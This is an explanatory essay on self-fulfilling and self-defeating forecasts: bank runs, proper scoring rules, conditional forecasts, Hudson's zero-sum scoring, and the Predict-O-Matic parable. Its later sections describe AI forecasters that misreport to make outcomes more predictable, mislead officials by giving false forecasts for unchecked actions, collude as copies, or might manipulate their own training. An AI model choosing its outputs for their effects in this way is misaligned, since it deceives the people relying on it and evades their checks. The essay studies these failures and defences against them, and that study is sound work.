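Training did not select the forecasts for their effect either. The researchers fitted the model to records from before anyone used it, and it would give the same percentages whoever was reading. But monitoring could select for effect later. Suppose a group of hospitals tries many models and keeps using those with the highest AUC. The model that caused 20 deaths scores 0.71, and the one that saved 20 lives scores 0.60. The hospitals would keep the harmful model because the extra deaths had raised its score. Its forecasts would then be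 selected for their effect, much like those of the television forecasters who overestimate storms, although no one at the hospitals wanted this.

One reply is that the doctors are at fault, not the model, because they misused it by reading a forecast as advice. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) defend ordinary prediction models along these lines in *Precision psychiatry*. They argue that a model that identifies people at high risk under current care is useful if doctors respond by offering more help of a kind known to work on average. They attribute the potential for harm to misinterpretation and misuse, and ask developers to state exactly what a model predicts and how it should be used.

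They are right that the forecasts alone did not determine the harm. The centre could have used the same percentages to give priority to patients with fast-growing tumours. But it commissioned the model to support a rule for withholding treatment, so the developers could have foreseen this use. King and Mertens describe how nobody takes responsibility in such cases, because the people who made the prediction say they were only predicting and the people who used it say they were only relying on it. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that developers, deployers and regulators all have responsibilities here. A forecast for each treatment option would at least let doctors compare the options.

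Blaming the doctors also does not correct their false belief. A misreading that nobody foresaw is an accident. But if a developer knows that doctors take "poor prognosis" to mean "treatment is futile", and says nothing because the model sells better that way, he is using a true statement to deceive them, as Pavel did with Trofim.

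## A bank-run forecast with more than one correct answer

In the radiotherapy example, a model could be well calibrated while patients died who might have lived. With a bank run, two very different forecasts can each come true if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one in which the bank survives. A forecaster scored on accuracy may also get its best score by publishing a forecast it believes is wrong.

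### Merton's bank and the theorems of 1954

The sociologist Robert Merton made the bank run the standard example of a prediction that causes its own success. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable set in 1932, in which a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, a sound bank, is insolvent. Even a sound bank can't repay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them believe the rumour and queue for their money, the rumour comes true. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false. He warns that it leads to a "reign of error", because whoever predicted the collapse can cite it as proof that they were right all along.

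Depositors might have heard that the bank was insolvent, which was false when the rumour began, or that it was going to fail, which was false only as long as few people believed it. A forecast of a run is a claim of the second kind, but readers may easily take it as evidence for the first.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. Two papers from 1954 showed that such reactions do not by themselves rule out a correct forecast. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about market prices. Their reasoning also applies to a bank.

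Let *p* be the published chance of a run, and *f*(*p*) the actual chance once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. When *p* is 0, the actual chance can't be lower than the forecast, and when *p* is 1, it can't be higher. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump, the two must be equal for some *p*. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

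Real responses to a forecast sometimes jump. Suppose a government guarantees all deposits whenever the published chance of a run exceeds 50 per cent, and the actual chance is 5 per cent with the guarantee and 70 per cent without it. Every forecast up to 50 per cent is then too low, and every higher forecast is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different obstacle. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

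Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may also be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 method requires them to know the whole of *f*, including how far people will believe them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can learn to make calibrated forecasts without this knowledge by publishing forecasts, observing what happens and adjusting. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, and comparable bank runs are rare.

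Perdomo's method works even when *f* jumps, because the forecaster can choose at random. In the example of the guarantee, the forecaster could publish 50 per cent about seven times in ten and 50.1 per cent the rest of the time. Runs would then follow about half of the forecasts, and anyone who treated 50 and 50.1 as the same number would find them well calibrated. But the chance of a run would be 70 per cent after a forecast of 50 and 5 per cent after a forecast of 50.1, so neither forecast would be useful to a depositor.

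### How scoring rules reward honesty

A *scoring rule* awards points to a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is *proper* if, for a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is *q*, no announcement has a higher expected score than *q*. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a lower expected score. Both definitions assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

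For a forecast *p* of a yes-or-no event, two widely used strictly proper rules are:

| | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule | 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² | 1 − 2*p*² |
| Logarithmic rule | ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) |

Under the quadratic rule, someone who forecasts a 70 per cent chance of a run scores 0.82 if there is one and 0.02 if there isn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the scores are −0.36 and −1.20. The logarithmic rule gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens. Developers also use this rule, with its sign reversed, as the measure of error when they train language models to predict text.

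The expected quadratic score of a forecaster who believes *q* and announces *p* is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = *q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero if *p* equals *q*. The rest, *q*² + (1 − *q*)², measures how predictable the event is. It equals 1 if the outcome is certain and 0.5 if it is a coin toss. A weather forecaster cannot change how predictable the weather is, so she can raise her expected score only by reducing the penalty. But if a forecast affects *q*, the forecaster can also raise her expected score by making the event more predictable.

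### Three correct forecasts and a wrong one that scores higher

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens in that situation. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is then

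*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. If the newspaper publishes 10 per cent, most readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, enough readers panic to raise the chance to 90 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the example only to show that there can be several fixed points, but their function also allows us to calculate how each forecast would score under the quadratic rule:

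| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Predictability | Cost of misreporting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The calm forecast of 10 per cent and the panic forecast of 90 per cent are both exactly right and get the same score. The forecast of 60 per cent is also right, but it scores lower because it leaves the outcome more uncertain.

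The forecast with the highest expected score is wrong. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the actual chance rises to 94.6 per cent. The forecaster loses 0.006 for misreporting the chance, but still scores 0.892 because the run is so predictable. Among forecasts that a run is unlikely, the best one announces about 3 per cent when the actual chance is about 8 per cent, and scores 0.844. A forecaster that maximises its expected score would therefore announce that a run is certain.

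The logarithmic rule penalises false certainty heavily enough to rule it out, but the best-scoring forecast can still be inaccurate. With the same function, that forecast is about 97 per cent, when the actual chance is about 94 per cent.

### Why exaggeration pays

At a fixed point, a small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error. The gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the size of the change. If the newspaper publishes 91 per cent instead of 90, the actual chance rises to about 90.6 per cent. The penalty is about 0.00003, while predictability rises by about 0.01, several hundred times as much.

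A fixed point can avoid this only in special cases, such as when a slight change in the forecast would not affect the outcome, or when a slight change in the actual chance would not change the predictability term, which happens at 50 per cent for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if readers' response is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad family, the best-scoring forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome. This holds for every strictly proper rule that is smooth enough.

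Having only one correct forecast doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, the only exactly correct forecast is 80 per cent, but below that the actual chance stays close to the forecast. If the forecaster announces 0 per cent, the actual chance is 2.4 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, this nearly accurate forecast scores 0.952, higher than the 0.68 for the correct forecast of 80 per cent.

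The direction of the misreport depends on how people respond. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two kinds of response. In one, the actual chance moves towards the forecast, as it might when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early. The forecaster then exaggerates, announcing a higher chance than the original if the original was above 50 per cent and a lower one if it was below. In the other, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, for example because supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. The forecaster then scores better by announcing a chance closer to 50 per cent than the original.

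Chan also considers audits that penalise forecasters for misreporting. Suppose the original chance is 70 per cent and moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. Under the quadratic rule, Chan's formula gives a best announcement of 80 per cent with no audits and 75 per cent with a moderate penalty. A larger penalty brings the best announcement closer to 70 per cent, but never all the way. Paying forecasters a flat fee and relying on the audit alone makes honest reporting their best choice, but the auditor would need an independent way to measure how far the forecast was from the truth. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

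### How large the error can be

For the quadratic rule, calculus gives a simple expression for the error. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 100 per cent, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the number of percentage points by which the actual chance rises for each extra point in the forecast. The error is therefore the forecaster's influence multiplied by the distance of its forecast from 50 per cent. If its influence never exceeds 0.2, the error can't be more than 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for differentiable rules in general. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit for the same influence is about 4.5 points.

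For yes-or-no events, designers can make the error as small as they like by using a different proper scoring rule, in which the penalty for a misreport of a given size grows with the forecast *p* in proportion to *e*^(*Kp*). The error is then at most the forecaster's influence divided by *K*. If the influence is at most one-half, keeping the error within one percentage point requires a *K* of 50. But a misreport near two-thirds would then be penalized more than 4,000 times as heavily as an equal misreport near one-half, so a machine trained on this rule might barely learn to forecast accurately near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight bound has a similar defect.

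These rules also still favour some fixed points over others. With *K* at 50, the newspaper's best forecast is about 93 per cent, when the actual chance is about 92. That forecast is nearly accurate, but a panic is still likely. If the designers reverse the rule, so that penalties grow as the forecast falls, the best forecast is about 9 per cent, which is also nearly accurate. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides whether the bank is likely to survive, possibly without realising it.

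Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast about the bank might distinguish between no run, a run that the bank survives and a run that destroys it. The forecaster can then shift its report in a direction that would barely change its score if the report were true, while readers respond in another direction that makes the outcome more predictable. They also prove that when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

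They also ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. One set had five possible outcomes, and a random linear function determined how the forecast changed their probabilities. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average error under the quadratic rule was 0.10, measured as the distance between the announced and actual probabilities. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another would produce an error of about that size. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 per cent are common in this setting. The simulations show what can happen when a forecaster has a lot of influence, but not how much influence real forecasters have, because the functions were not based on any actual audience.

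### What repeated retraining does instead

Research on performative prediction uses two standards for a good forecast. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score once its effect on the outcome is included. It is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes this one produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the newspaper's case, the optimal forecast under the quadratic rule is 100 per cent, while 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all stable.

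Repeated retraining can settle on different forecasts depending on where it starts. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast about many similar banks, records how often runs follow, and retrains its model to forecast that rate. If it starts at 55 per cent, runs follow in 53.8 per cent of cases. It then publishes 53.8 per cent, and the rate falls to 52.3 per cent. The forecasts keep falling until they settle at 10 per cent. If it starts at 65 per cent, runs follow in 66 per cent of cases, and the forecasts rise until they settle at 90 per cent.

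The forecast of 60 per cent is correct, but retraining would almost never settle there. Near 60 per cent, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance of a run by about 1.2 points, so small errors grow. Near 10 per cent it raises the chance by only 0.4 points, and near 90 per cent by 0.64, so errors shrink. If a higher forecast made a run less likely, and the effect were strong enough, retraining could swing back and forth without settling.

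Retraining doesn't lead to the forecast of 100 per cent, because each round takes the recorded outcomes as given and rewards the model only for matching them, not for having made them more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures have the same property. Small adjustments after each outcome can lead to fixed points, and a prediction market ends up near one if each trader has little effect on the price. But if the newspaper tried many forecasts and kept whichever had the highest average score, it would end up announcing that a run is certain. It is a separate question which of these procedures ordinary machine learning resembles.

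Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster should settle for a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because people can't rely on a published number if the actual chance may be very different. Perdomo argues that a good predictor should steer the outcome. In his example, the actual chance is always one point closer to the middle than the forecast. The calibrated forecasts stay at about 50 per cent and are no use for predicting what will happen, but a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent is wrong by only one point and makes the outcome almost certain.

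Perdomo's argument is convincing if somebody has decided which outcome is worth steering towards, and he notes that designers can build such a preference into the score. Without that preference, the quadratic rule favours whichever outcome the forecaster can make closer to certain, which in the newspaper's case is a run.

### Whether the forecaster deceives its readers

The forecaster that maximises its quadratic score announces that a run is certain. Readers who take this literally form a false belief, though only a slightly inaccurate one, since the actual chance is 94.6 per cent. They would make a more serious mistake if they concluded that the bank was going to fail whatever the newspaper published.

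This forecast is selected because publishing it frightens more depositors, which makes a run more likely. If the chance of a run had stayed at 90 per cent whatever the newspaper published, announcing 100 per cent would have scored 0.80, less than the 0.82 for truthfully announcing 90 per cent.

The forecaster also believes that its announcement is false. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that it has beliefs about what will follow from each forecast, which it needs to work out the highest-scoring one. Here it believes 94.6 per cent but announces 100. Palacio-Vera describes the same possibility for human forecasters, who could publish a false prediction while privately holding a correct one if they knew exactly how far people believed them.

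The example therefore contains every step of the deception argument. The forecaster has an accurate model of its readers, and its score depends on what they believe. It can score at most 0.82 if they believe the truth, but it can reach 0.892 if they believe something false. Its designers may have rewarded it only for accuracy, but it is no longer a pure predictor, because it chooses its outputs for their effects.

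By contrast, if a forecaster merely reports a fixed point, say 90 per cent, readers who believe there is a 90 per cent chance of a run are right. But they may wrongly believe, like the depositors in Merton's parable, that the bank is unsound. They may also make what King and Mertens call a process mistake by assuming that the danger would have been just as great without the forecast. They can't tell from the published number that 10 per cent would have been equally correct.

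The forecaster doesn't represent the published number as false, because at a fixed point its announcement matches its belief. It could in principle represent the readers' further belief about the bank's soundness as false, but it can arrive at 90 per cent without representing that belief at all.

Whether the newspaper's forecast is selected for its effect depends on how the newspaper reached that fixed point. If it retrained its model from a starting forecast of 65 per cent, no step compared panic with calm and selected panic. Readers' reactions did shape the result, because the model moved towards whatever its own forecasts led to. But it would have moved towards calm just as readily from a starting forecast of 55 per cent.

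A better test here than keeping the weather fixed and varying the listener is to keep the readers the same and change the scoring rule. Varying the readers works poorly because their behaviour is being forecast, so even an honest forecast should change if they become more nervous. When the designers reverse the exponential rule, the forecast that maximises the score moves from about 93 per cent to about 9 per cent. But under full retraining from the same starting forecast, every strictly proper rule leads to the same final forecast, because each round matches the recorded rate.

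A forecaster with no goals still has to publish one number, and accuracy doesn't determine which. Its designers could make it prefer the fixed point with fewer runs, but then it would be choosing forecasts for their effects, even if most people approved of the choice. It could instead privately show the newspaper's editor what would follow from each possible forecast and let her choose. This resembles giving conditional forecasts and shares some of their difficulties. If the editor published 90 per cent because panic sells newspapers, she would be choosing the forecast for its effect, and she could still truthfully call it accurate.

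## A pandemic forecast that prevents what it predicts

The bank in the newspaper example had three correct forecasts. Some events have none, because people respond to every possible forecast in a way that makes it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster publishes the chance that there will be many cases. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, officials impose social distancing, which always prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing, and there are always many cases.

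A forecast of 80 per cent therefore leads to distancing, which cuts the actual chance to zero. After a forecast of 20 per cent, officials do nothing, and the actual chance is 100 per cent. Even the best forecasts, those close to 50 per cent, are wrong by about 50 points.

Most epidemiologists would be glad if a forecast proved wrong because people acted on it. But people who hear a frightening forecast and then see few cases may conclude that the danger was never real. Self-defeating forecasts can also do direct harm. *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia patients whose low predicted risk misleads the staff who decide how urgently to treat them.

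### Why no single number is correct

The 1954 theorem does not apply here because the actual chance jumps from 100 per cent to zero as the forecast passes 50, so it never equals the forecast. A correct forecast would exist if people's response changed gradually with the forecast. For example, if the chance of distancing always equalled the published forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, though it would tell people little about the virus.

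In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) argues that such jumps are common. For example, many shoppers who would pay $39.99 refuse to pay $40, and voters read polls in round numbers. Harel calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true before people believed them, and a later prediction of the same quantity is false because people believed it and reacted. Scientists predicted, for instance, that the snow leopard would soon die out, governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the endangered list.

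Harel prefers this before-and-after comparison to asking what would have happened if nobody had heard the prediction, because scientists can check the comparison against data. But they can check only part of the definition this way. It also requires that the reaction was enough to make the prediction false, and judging that requires an estimate of what would have happened without that reaction. For a new virus, there may also be no earlier predictions to compare.

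Harel calls a reaction *weak* if it is predictable and people are not trying to prove the forecast wrong. The officials' reaction is weak, and so are most reactions to economic forecasts. When a reaction is weak, a correct forecast may or may not exist. A *strong* reaction is unpredictable because somebody invents something new, such as a device to deflect an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth. In a *vicious* reaction, people want the forecast to fail.

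The philosopher Amanda Askell describes a vicious reaction in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy, provided they don't see the prediction. Bob, a rebellious test subject, does the opposite of what it predicts. If it shows him a chance of 50 per cent or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it shows him a lower chance, he does. The researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its prediction.

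Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true: that the machine can accurately predict any process, that Bob always departs from the prediction, and that Bob can see the prediction before he acts. She is inclined to give up the first, and compares the case to the halting problem, the proof that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Even a machine that predicted exactly how Bob would respond to each number could still have no correct number to show him.

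Grunberg and Modigliani thought that such behaviour had little practical importance. Harel suggests that companies may sometimes create shortages on purpose to discredit the forecasts behind a government price cap, but admits that this would be hard to verify because the companies would hide it.

If every possible forecast would be wrong, a forecaster that maximises its score will choose the error that lowers its score least. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Repeated retraining would make the forecast for these patients swing back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximised its score would announce exactly 70 per cent, so they would get no extra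 care and 90 per cent of them would die. If it announced 71 per cent, they would get extra care and only 20 per cent would die, but the forecast would be much less accurate.

### A separate forecast for each action

Officials deciding on distancing need to know what will happen with it and without it. A conditional forecast gives them a prediction for each choice. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that the chance of many cases is 100 per cent without distancing and zero with it. Both numbers are still correct after the officials choose distancing. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for several levels of future emissions.

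This doesn't help with Bob, because the forecast is about his own action. A forecast that he will press the button if he presses it is correct but useless.

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if its probability, given the action, does not depend on the forecast. In that case, exactly one correct conditional forecast exists. They also consider a forecaster who knows what can influence what, but not how strongly or in which direction. To be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists, this forecaster needs the forecast to give no further information about the outcome once the action is known.

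This condition can fail in two main ways. One is that the forecast affects the outcome by another route. If the public reads that an outbreak is certain without distancing, many people may stay at home even if officials do nothing, and the forecast will be wrong. The forecaster could deal with this by giving a number for each combination of official policy and public behaviour.

The other is that officials act on information the forecaster doesn't have. Suppose they impose distancing if the forecast is bad or if hospitals send alarming reports. If they impose it after a mild forecast, the hospital reports were probably alarming, so the outbreak is likely to be worse than usual. The correct number for "with distancing" therefore depends on what the forecaster published.

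Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention that researchers forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland took the simpler precaution of predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect.

### An adviser with a reason to mislead

Conditional forecasts create a new problem because officials can check only the forecast for the action they take. Suppose the true chance of many cases is 90 per cent without distancing and 40 per cent with it. The officials choose whichever action has the lower forecast and use the quadratic rule to pay their adviser for that action's forecast.

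| | Forecast without distancing | Forecast with distancing | Officials' choice | Actual chance of many cases | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 90% | 40% | Distancing | 40% | 0.52 |
| Misleading adviser | 90% | 95% | No distancing | 90% | 0.82 |

The misleading adviser scores higher because an outbreak that is 90 per cent likely is easier to predict than one that is 40 per cent likely. Its false forecast does not lower its score, since nobody finds out what would have happened with distancing. Its other forecast is exactly right, so anyone reviewing its record would find no fault.

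Hudson recounts a 2010 proof by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no *symmetric* scoring rule can solve this problem for a single adviser if the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast they like best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards a correct forecast of disaster as much as a correct forecast of recovery.

When there are two outcomes, a symmetric scoring rule gives an honest adviser the same expected score for an event with a 90 per cent chance as for one with a 10 per cent chance. If the rule is also strictly proper, the expected score is lowest at 50 per cent and rises towards both ends. An honest forecast of 90 per cent therefore has a higher expected score than an honest forecast of 40 per cent. The officials prefer the 40 per cent chance, so the adviser gains by talking them out of it.

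The adviser in the table is at least honest about the action that officials take. Boeken and colleagues prove that even this honesty can fail if the forecaster's audience may respond in any way. For example, fatalistic officials might impose distancing unless the adviser says that an outbreak is certain without it, in which case they give up and do nothing. An honest adviser still scores 0.52, but one who exaggerates the 90 per cent to 100 scores 0.80, even after the penalty for a wrong forecast that the officials can check.

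### Other ways of paying a single adviser

The officials could abandon symmetry and pay the adviser more when there are few cases. If they pay 1 for few cases and nothing for many, the adviser expects 0.6 with distancing and 0.1 without it, so it will recommend distancing. But it could still report any numbers that lead to this choice. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, which gives the adviser a reason to report the 40 per cent chance of many cases honestly. The bonus is too small to outweigh the 0.5 difference in expected pay between the two actions.

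But the adviser now has a goal, which restores the second step of the deception argument. Getting the case count falsified would earn it as much as preventing the outbreak. Hudson similarly objects that the method can fail when outcomes change the decision maker's preferences or ability to report them. Officials would also have to put a value on every outcome in advance, which is much harder when more than the number of cases is at stake.

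Another approach is for the officials to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues (2014) show that honesty is strictly the best policy for every action only if the decision maker gives each action some chance of being chosen. The officials must also give more weight to the score for an action they rarely take, so if they take it one time in a hundred, they multiply its score by a hundred. In the example, the adviser would then lose about 0.6 points on average for the false forecast of 95 per cent. But the officials would sometimes have to let an epidemic spread because a random draw required it, and it is doubtful that they would do so.

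Boeken and colleagues also propose marking a forecast only by its distance from the actual frequency, which officials can estimate from repeated cases. The adviser then gets no credit for making the outcome predictable. Both advisers in the table would get the same perfect mark, so the misleading one would gain nothing from its false forecast but would not be penalized for it. The estimate also requires at least two results for the same action, and preferably many more, which pandemics are unlikely to provide.

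### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero. If the officials choose a more predictable action, every honest forecaster's own score rises by the same amount, so their rewards stay the same and none of them gains from making the world more predictable.

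The officials also need a rule for when forecasts differ. In the main version, they believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both correctly predict 90 per cent without distancing.

| A's forecast with distancing | B's forecast with distancing | Officials' choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Distancing | 0 | 0 |
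| 95% | 40% | Distancing | −0.605 | +0.605 |
| 95% | 95% | No distancing | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A's false forecast fails to stop distancing, so the officials can check it. In the last row, both mislead successfully, but either could get 0.605 by switching to the truth. Making a bad action look good doesn't help either. If A claimed that the chance without distancing was only 20 per cent, the officials would do nothing, and A would lose 0.98 to B.

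Hudson proves that this works in general with two or more forecasters. It is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only scores of this zero-sum form can achieve this. Hudson infers that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

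Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, because forecasters may have no reason to be exact about them, even though they have no reason to lie. If the officials are willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions, they can get honest forecasts for all of them without risking the terrible ones.

The actions also need to be specific. "Distancing" could mean closing schools or banning large gatherings, and a forecaster could still influence which one the officials choose. Listing every variation might produce thousands of options, but the officials can ask about each half of the list, discard the worse half, and repeat. With 1,000 options, this takes about ten comparisons.

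### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, which also depended on eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting models to account for how their forecasts affected this choice, which gave them an incentive to manipulate it.

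Without the zero-sum score, the models became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better. The differences were statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters or used a different scoring rule.

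These results show that the method can work in practice, when ordinary training methods search for the best forecasts, as well as in theory. They are weaker evidence about real decisions, since the environment was tiny and the models could try each action many times.

### Forecasters who know different things or work together

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves open the theory for forecasters with different information. In the experiments, the two versions of a model disagreed because the training method randomly switched off parts of the network, which is not much like two experts disagreeing because they have different evidence.

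Forecasters may again have an incentive to mislead if they have different information. Suppose the true chance of many cases is 60 per cent without distancing and 40 per cent with it. Forecaster B mistakenly puts the chance without distancing at 100 per cent, and A knows this. If both report honestly, the officials choose distancing and both score zero. But if A claims that the chance without distancing is 39 per cent, the officials do nothing. A's forecast is wrong by 21 points and B's by 40, so A gains about 0.23. A leads the officials to the worse action because B's error is scored only if they do nothing.

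Even if no forecaster uses such a strategy, officials who believe the more favourable forecast will tend to choose actions that one of the forecasters overrates by mistake. Averaging the forecasts would reduce this problem, and Hudson proves that the main result still holds when there are two forecasters, but it can fail when there are more. If twelve forecasters all say that many cases are certain with distancing and 90 per cent likely without it, no single forecaster can change the averages enough to change the decision, so none gains by telling the truth about distancing.

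Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging works with any number of forecasters if groups of them can change their forecasts together whenever this benefits the group. Eleven of the twelve could switch to the true forecast, which would raise their scores and lower the twelfth's.

If all the forecasters collude to mislead the officials, they can't all gain points, because their scores always add up to zero, but they don't have to lose any either. If they had some other reason to prevent distancing, only the prospect that one of them would forecast honestly would stop them. This is a weak safeguard if the forecasters are copies of one AI system, since a copy may expect the others to do whatever it does.

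### What the officials come to believe

The officials who trust the single misleading adviser believe that distancing would make an outbreak slightly more likely, when it would cut the chance from 90 to 40 per cent. Their error is much larger than the one the newspaper's readers made about the chance of a bank run.

The adviser chose its false forecast for its effect on the officials' decision. One could confirm this by having the officials toss a coin to decide, with the same virus and scoring rule. The adviser could then no longer influence the choice, and the officials would check its distancing forecast half the time, so its best policy would be to report 40 per cent.

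An adviser that works out which report would score highest also represents the officials' belief as false. It has to predict that distancing would lower the chance to 40 per cent before it can calculate that an honest report would score only 0.52. It meets the traditional definition of deception, although it has no interest in whether people fall ill.

If training produced the false forecast, the adviser may have no accurate estimate for distancing anywhere inside it. Hudson explains that the manipulation in the first experiment reinforced itself. The worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to steer the decision maker away from that action, and training also discouraged corrections that would make the action more likely to be chosen. An adviser trained this way could be as mistaken as the officials, even though training had favoured its forecast because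 of the effect on them.

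## A forecasting machine that might learn to steer the world

Hudson deliberately trained models to account for their own influence, and they learned to manipulate a decision maker. Most developers reward a predictor only for accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether that can teach it to choose its answers for their effects.

Much of this debate goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the alignment researcher Abram Demski published in October 2019. It has the highest reader score of any post that LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, lists under *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*.

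### The argument of the parable

The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional machine that answers questions about the future, and its makers judge it only by its accuracy. The characters in the story argue about what such a machine would do.

An intern points out that people will act on the machine's answers, so some questions have several answers that would each come true. If the machine predicts that share prices will rise, people will buy and push prices up, but a predicted fall would also come true because people would sell. The machine can give only one answer, so it has to pick one somehow.

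If the machine chooses the prediction with the best expected score, it will favour a future that is easy to predict. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this could be dangerous because life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

An engineer is unsure whether the machine can consider such a choice. The machine doesn't store its answer separately from the event it predicts, so asking how likely the event is given the answer amounts to asking how likely the event is given itself.

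A mathematician adds that training only makes the machine's outputs more like what has already happened. Training doesn't search for the answer with the best consequences, so the machine may never reach a self-fulfilling answer. Its predictions could cycle instead.

An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by knowing something that others don't. A trader can also profit by secretly causing a surprise. Users of PredictIt, a political betting site, have created fake polls to fool other forecasters. If strategies inside the machine compete in this way, one could gain by making the world harder for its rivals to predict, which is the opposite of the first worry.

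The ending hints that part of the machine might learn to manipulate its own training. Demski later explained that he meant the ending partly to show that none of the characters had got it right, and that he was very uncertain himself.

### What a correction after each prediction rewards

The mathematician's point depends on how the machine learns. Most large predictors learn by *gradient descent*. After a prediction, the training program compares it with what happened and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the prediction would have been closer. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries various outputs, and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. Demski considers this difference critical. Gradient descent on predictions adjusts the machine toward what it should have said, treating the outcome as fixed even if the prediction helped to cause it.

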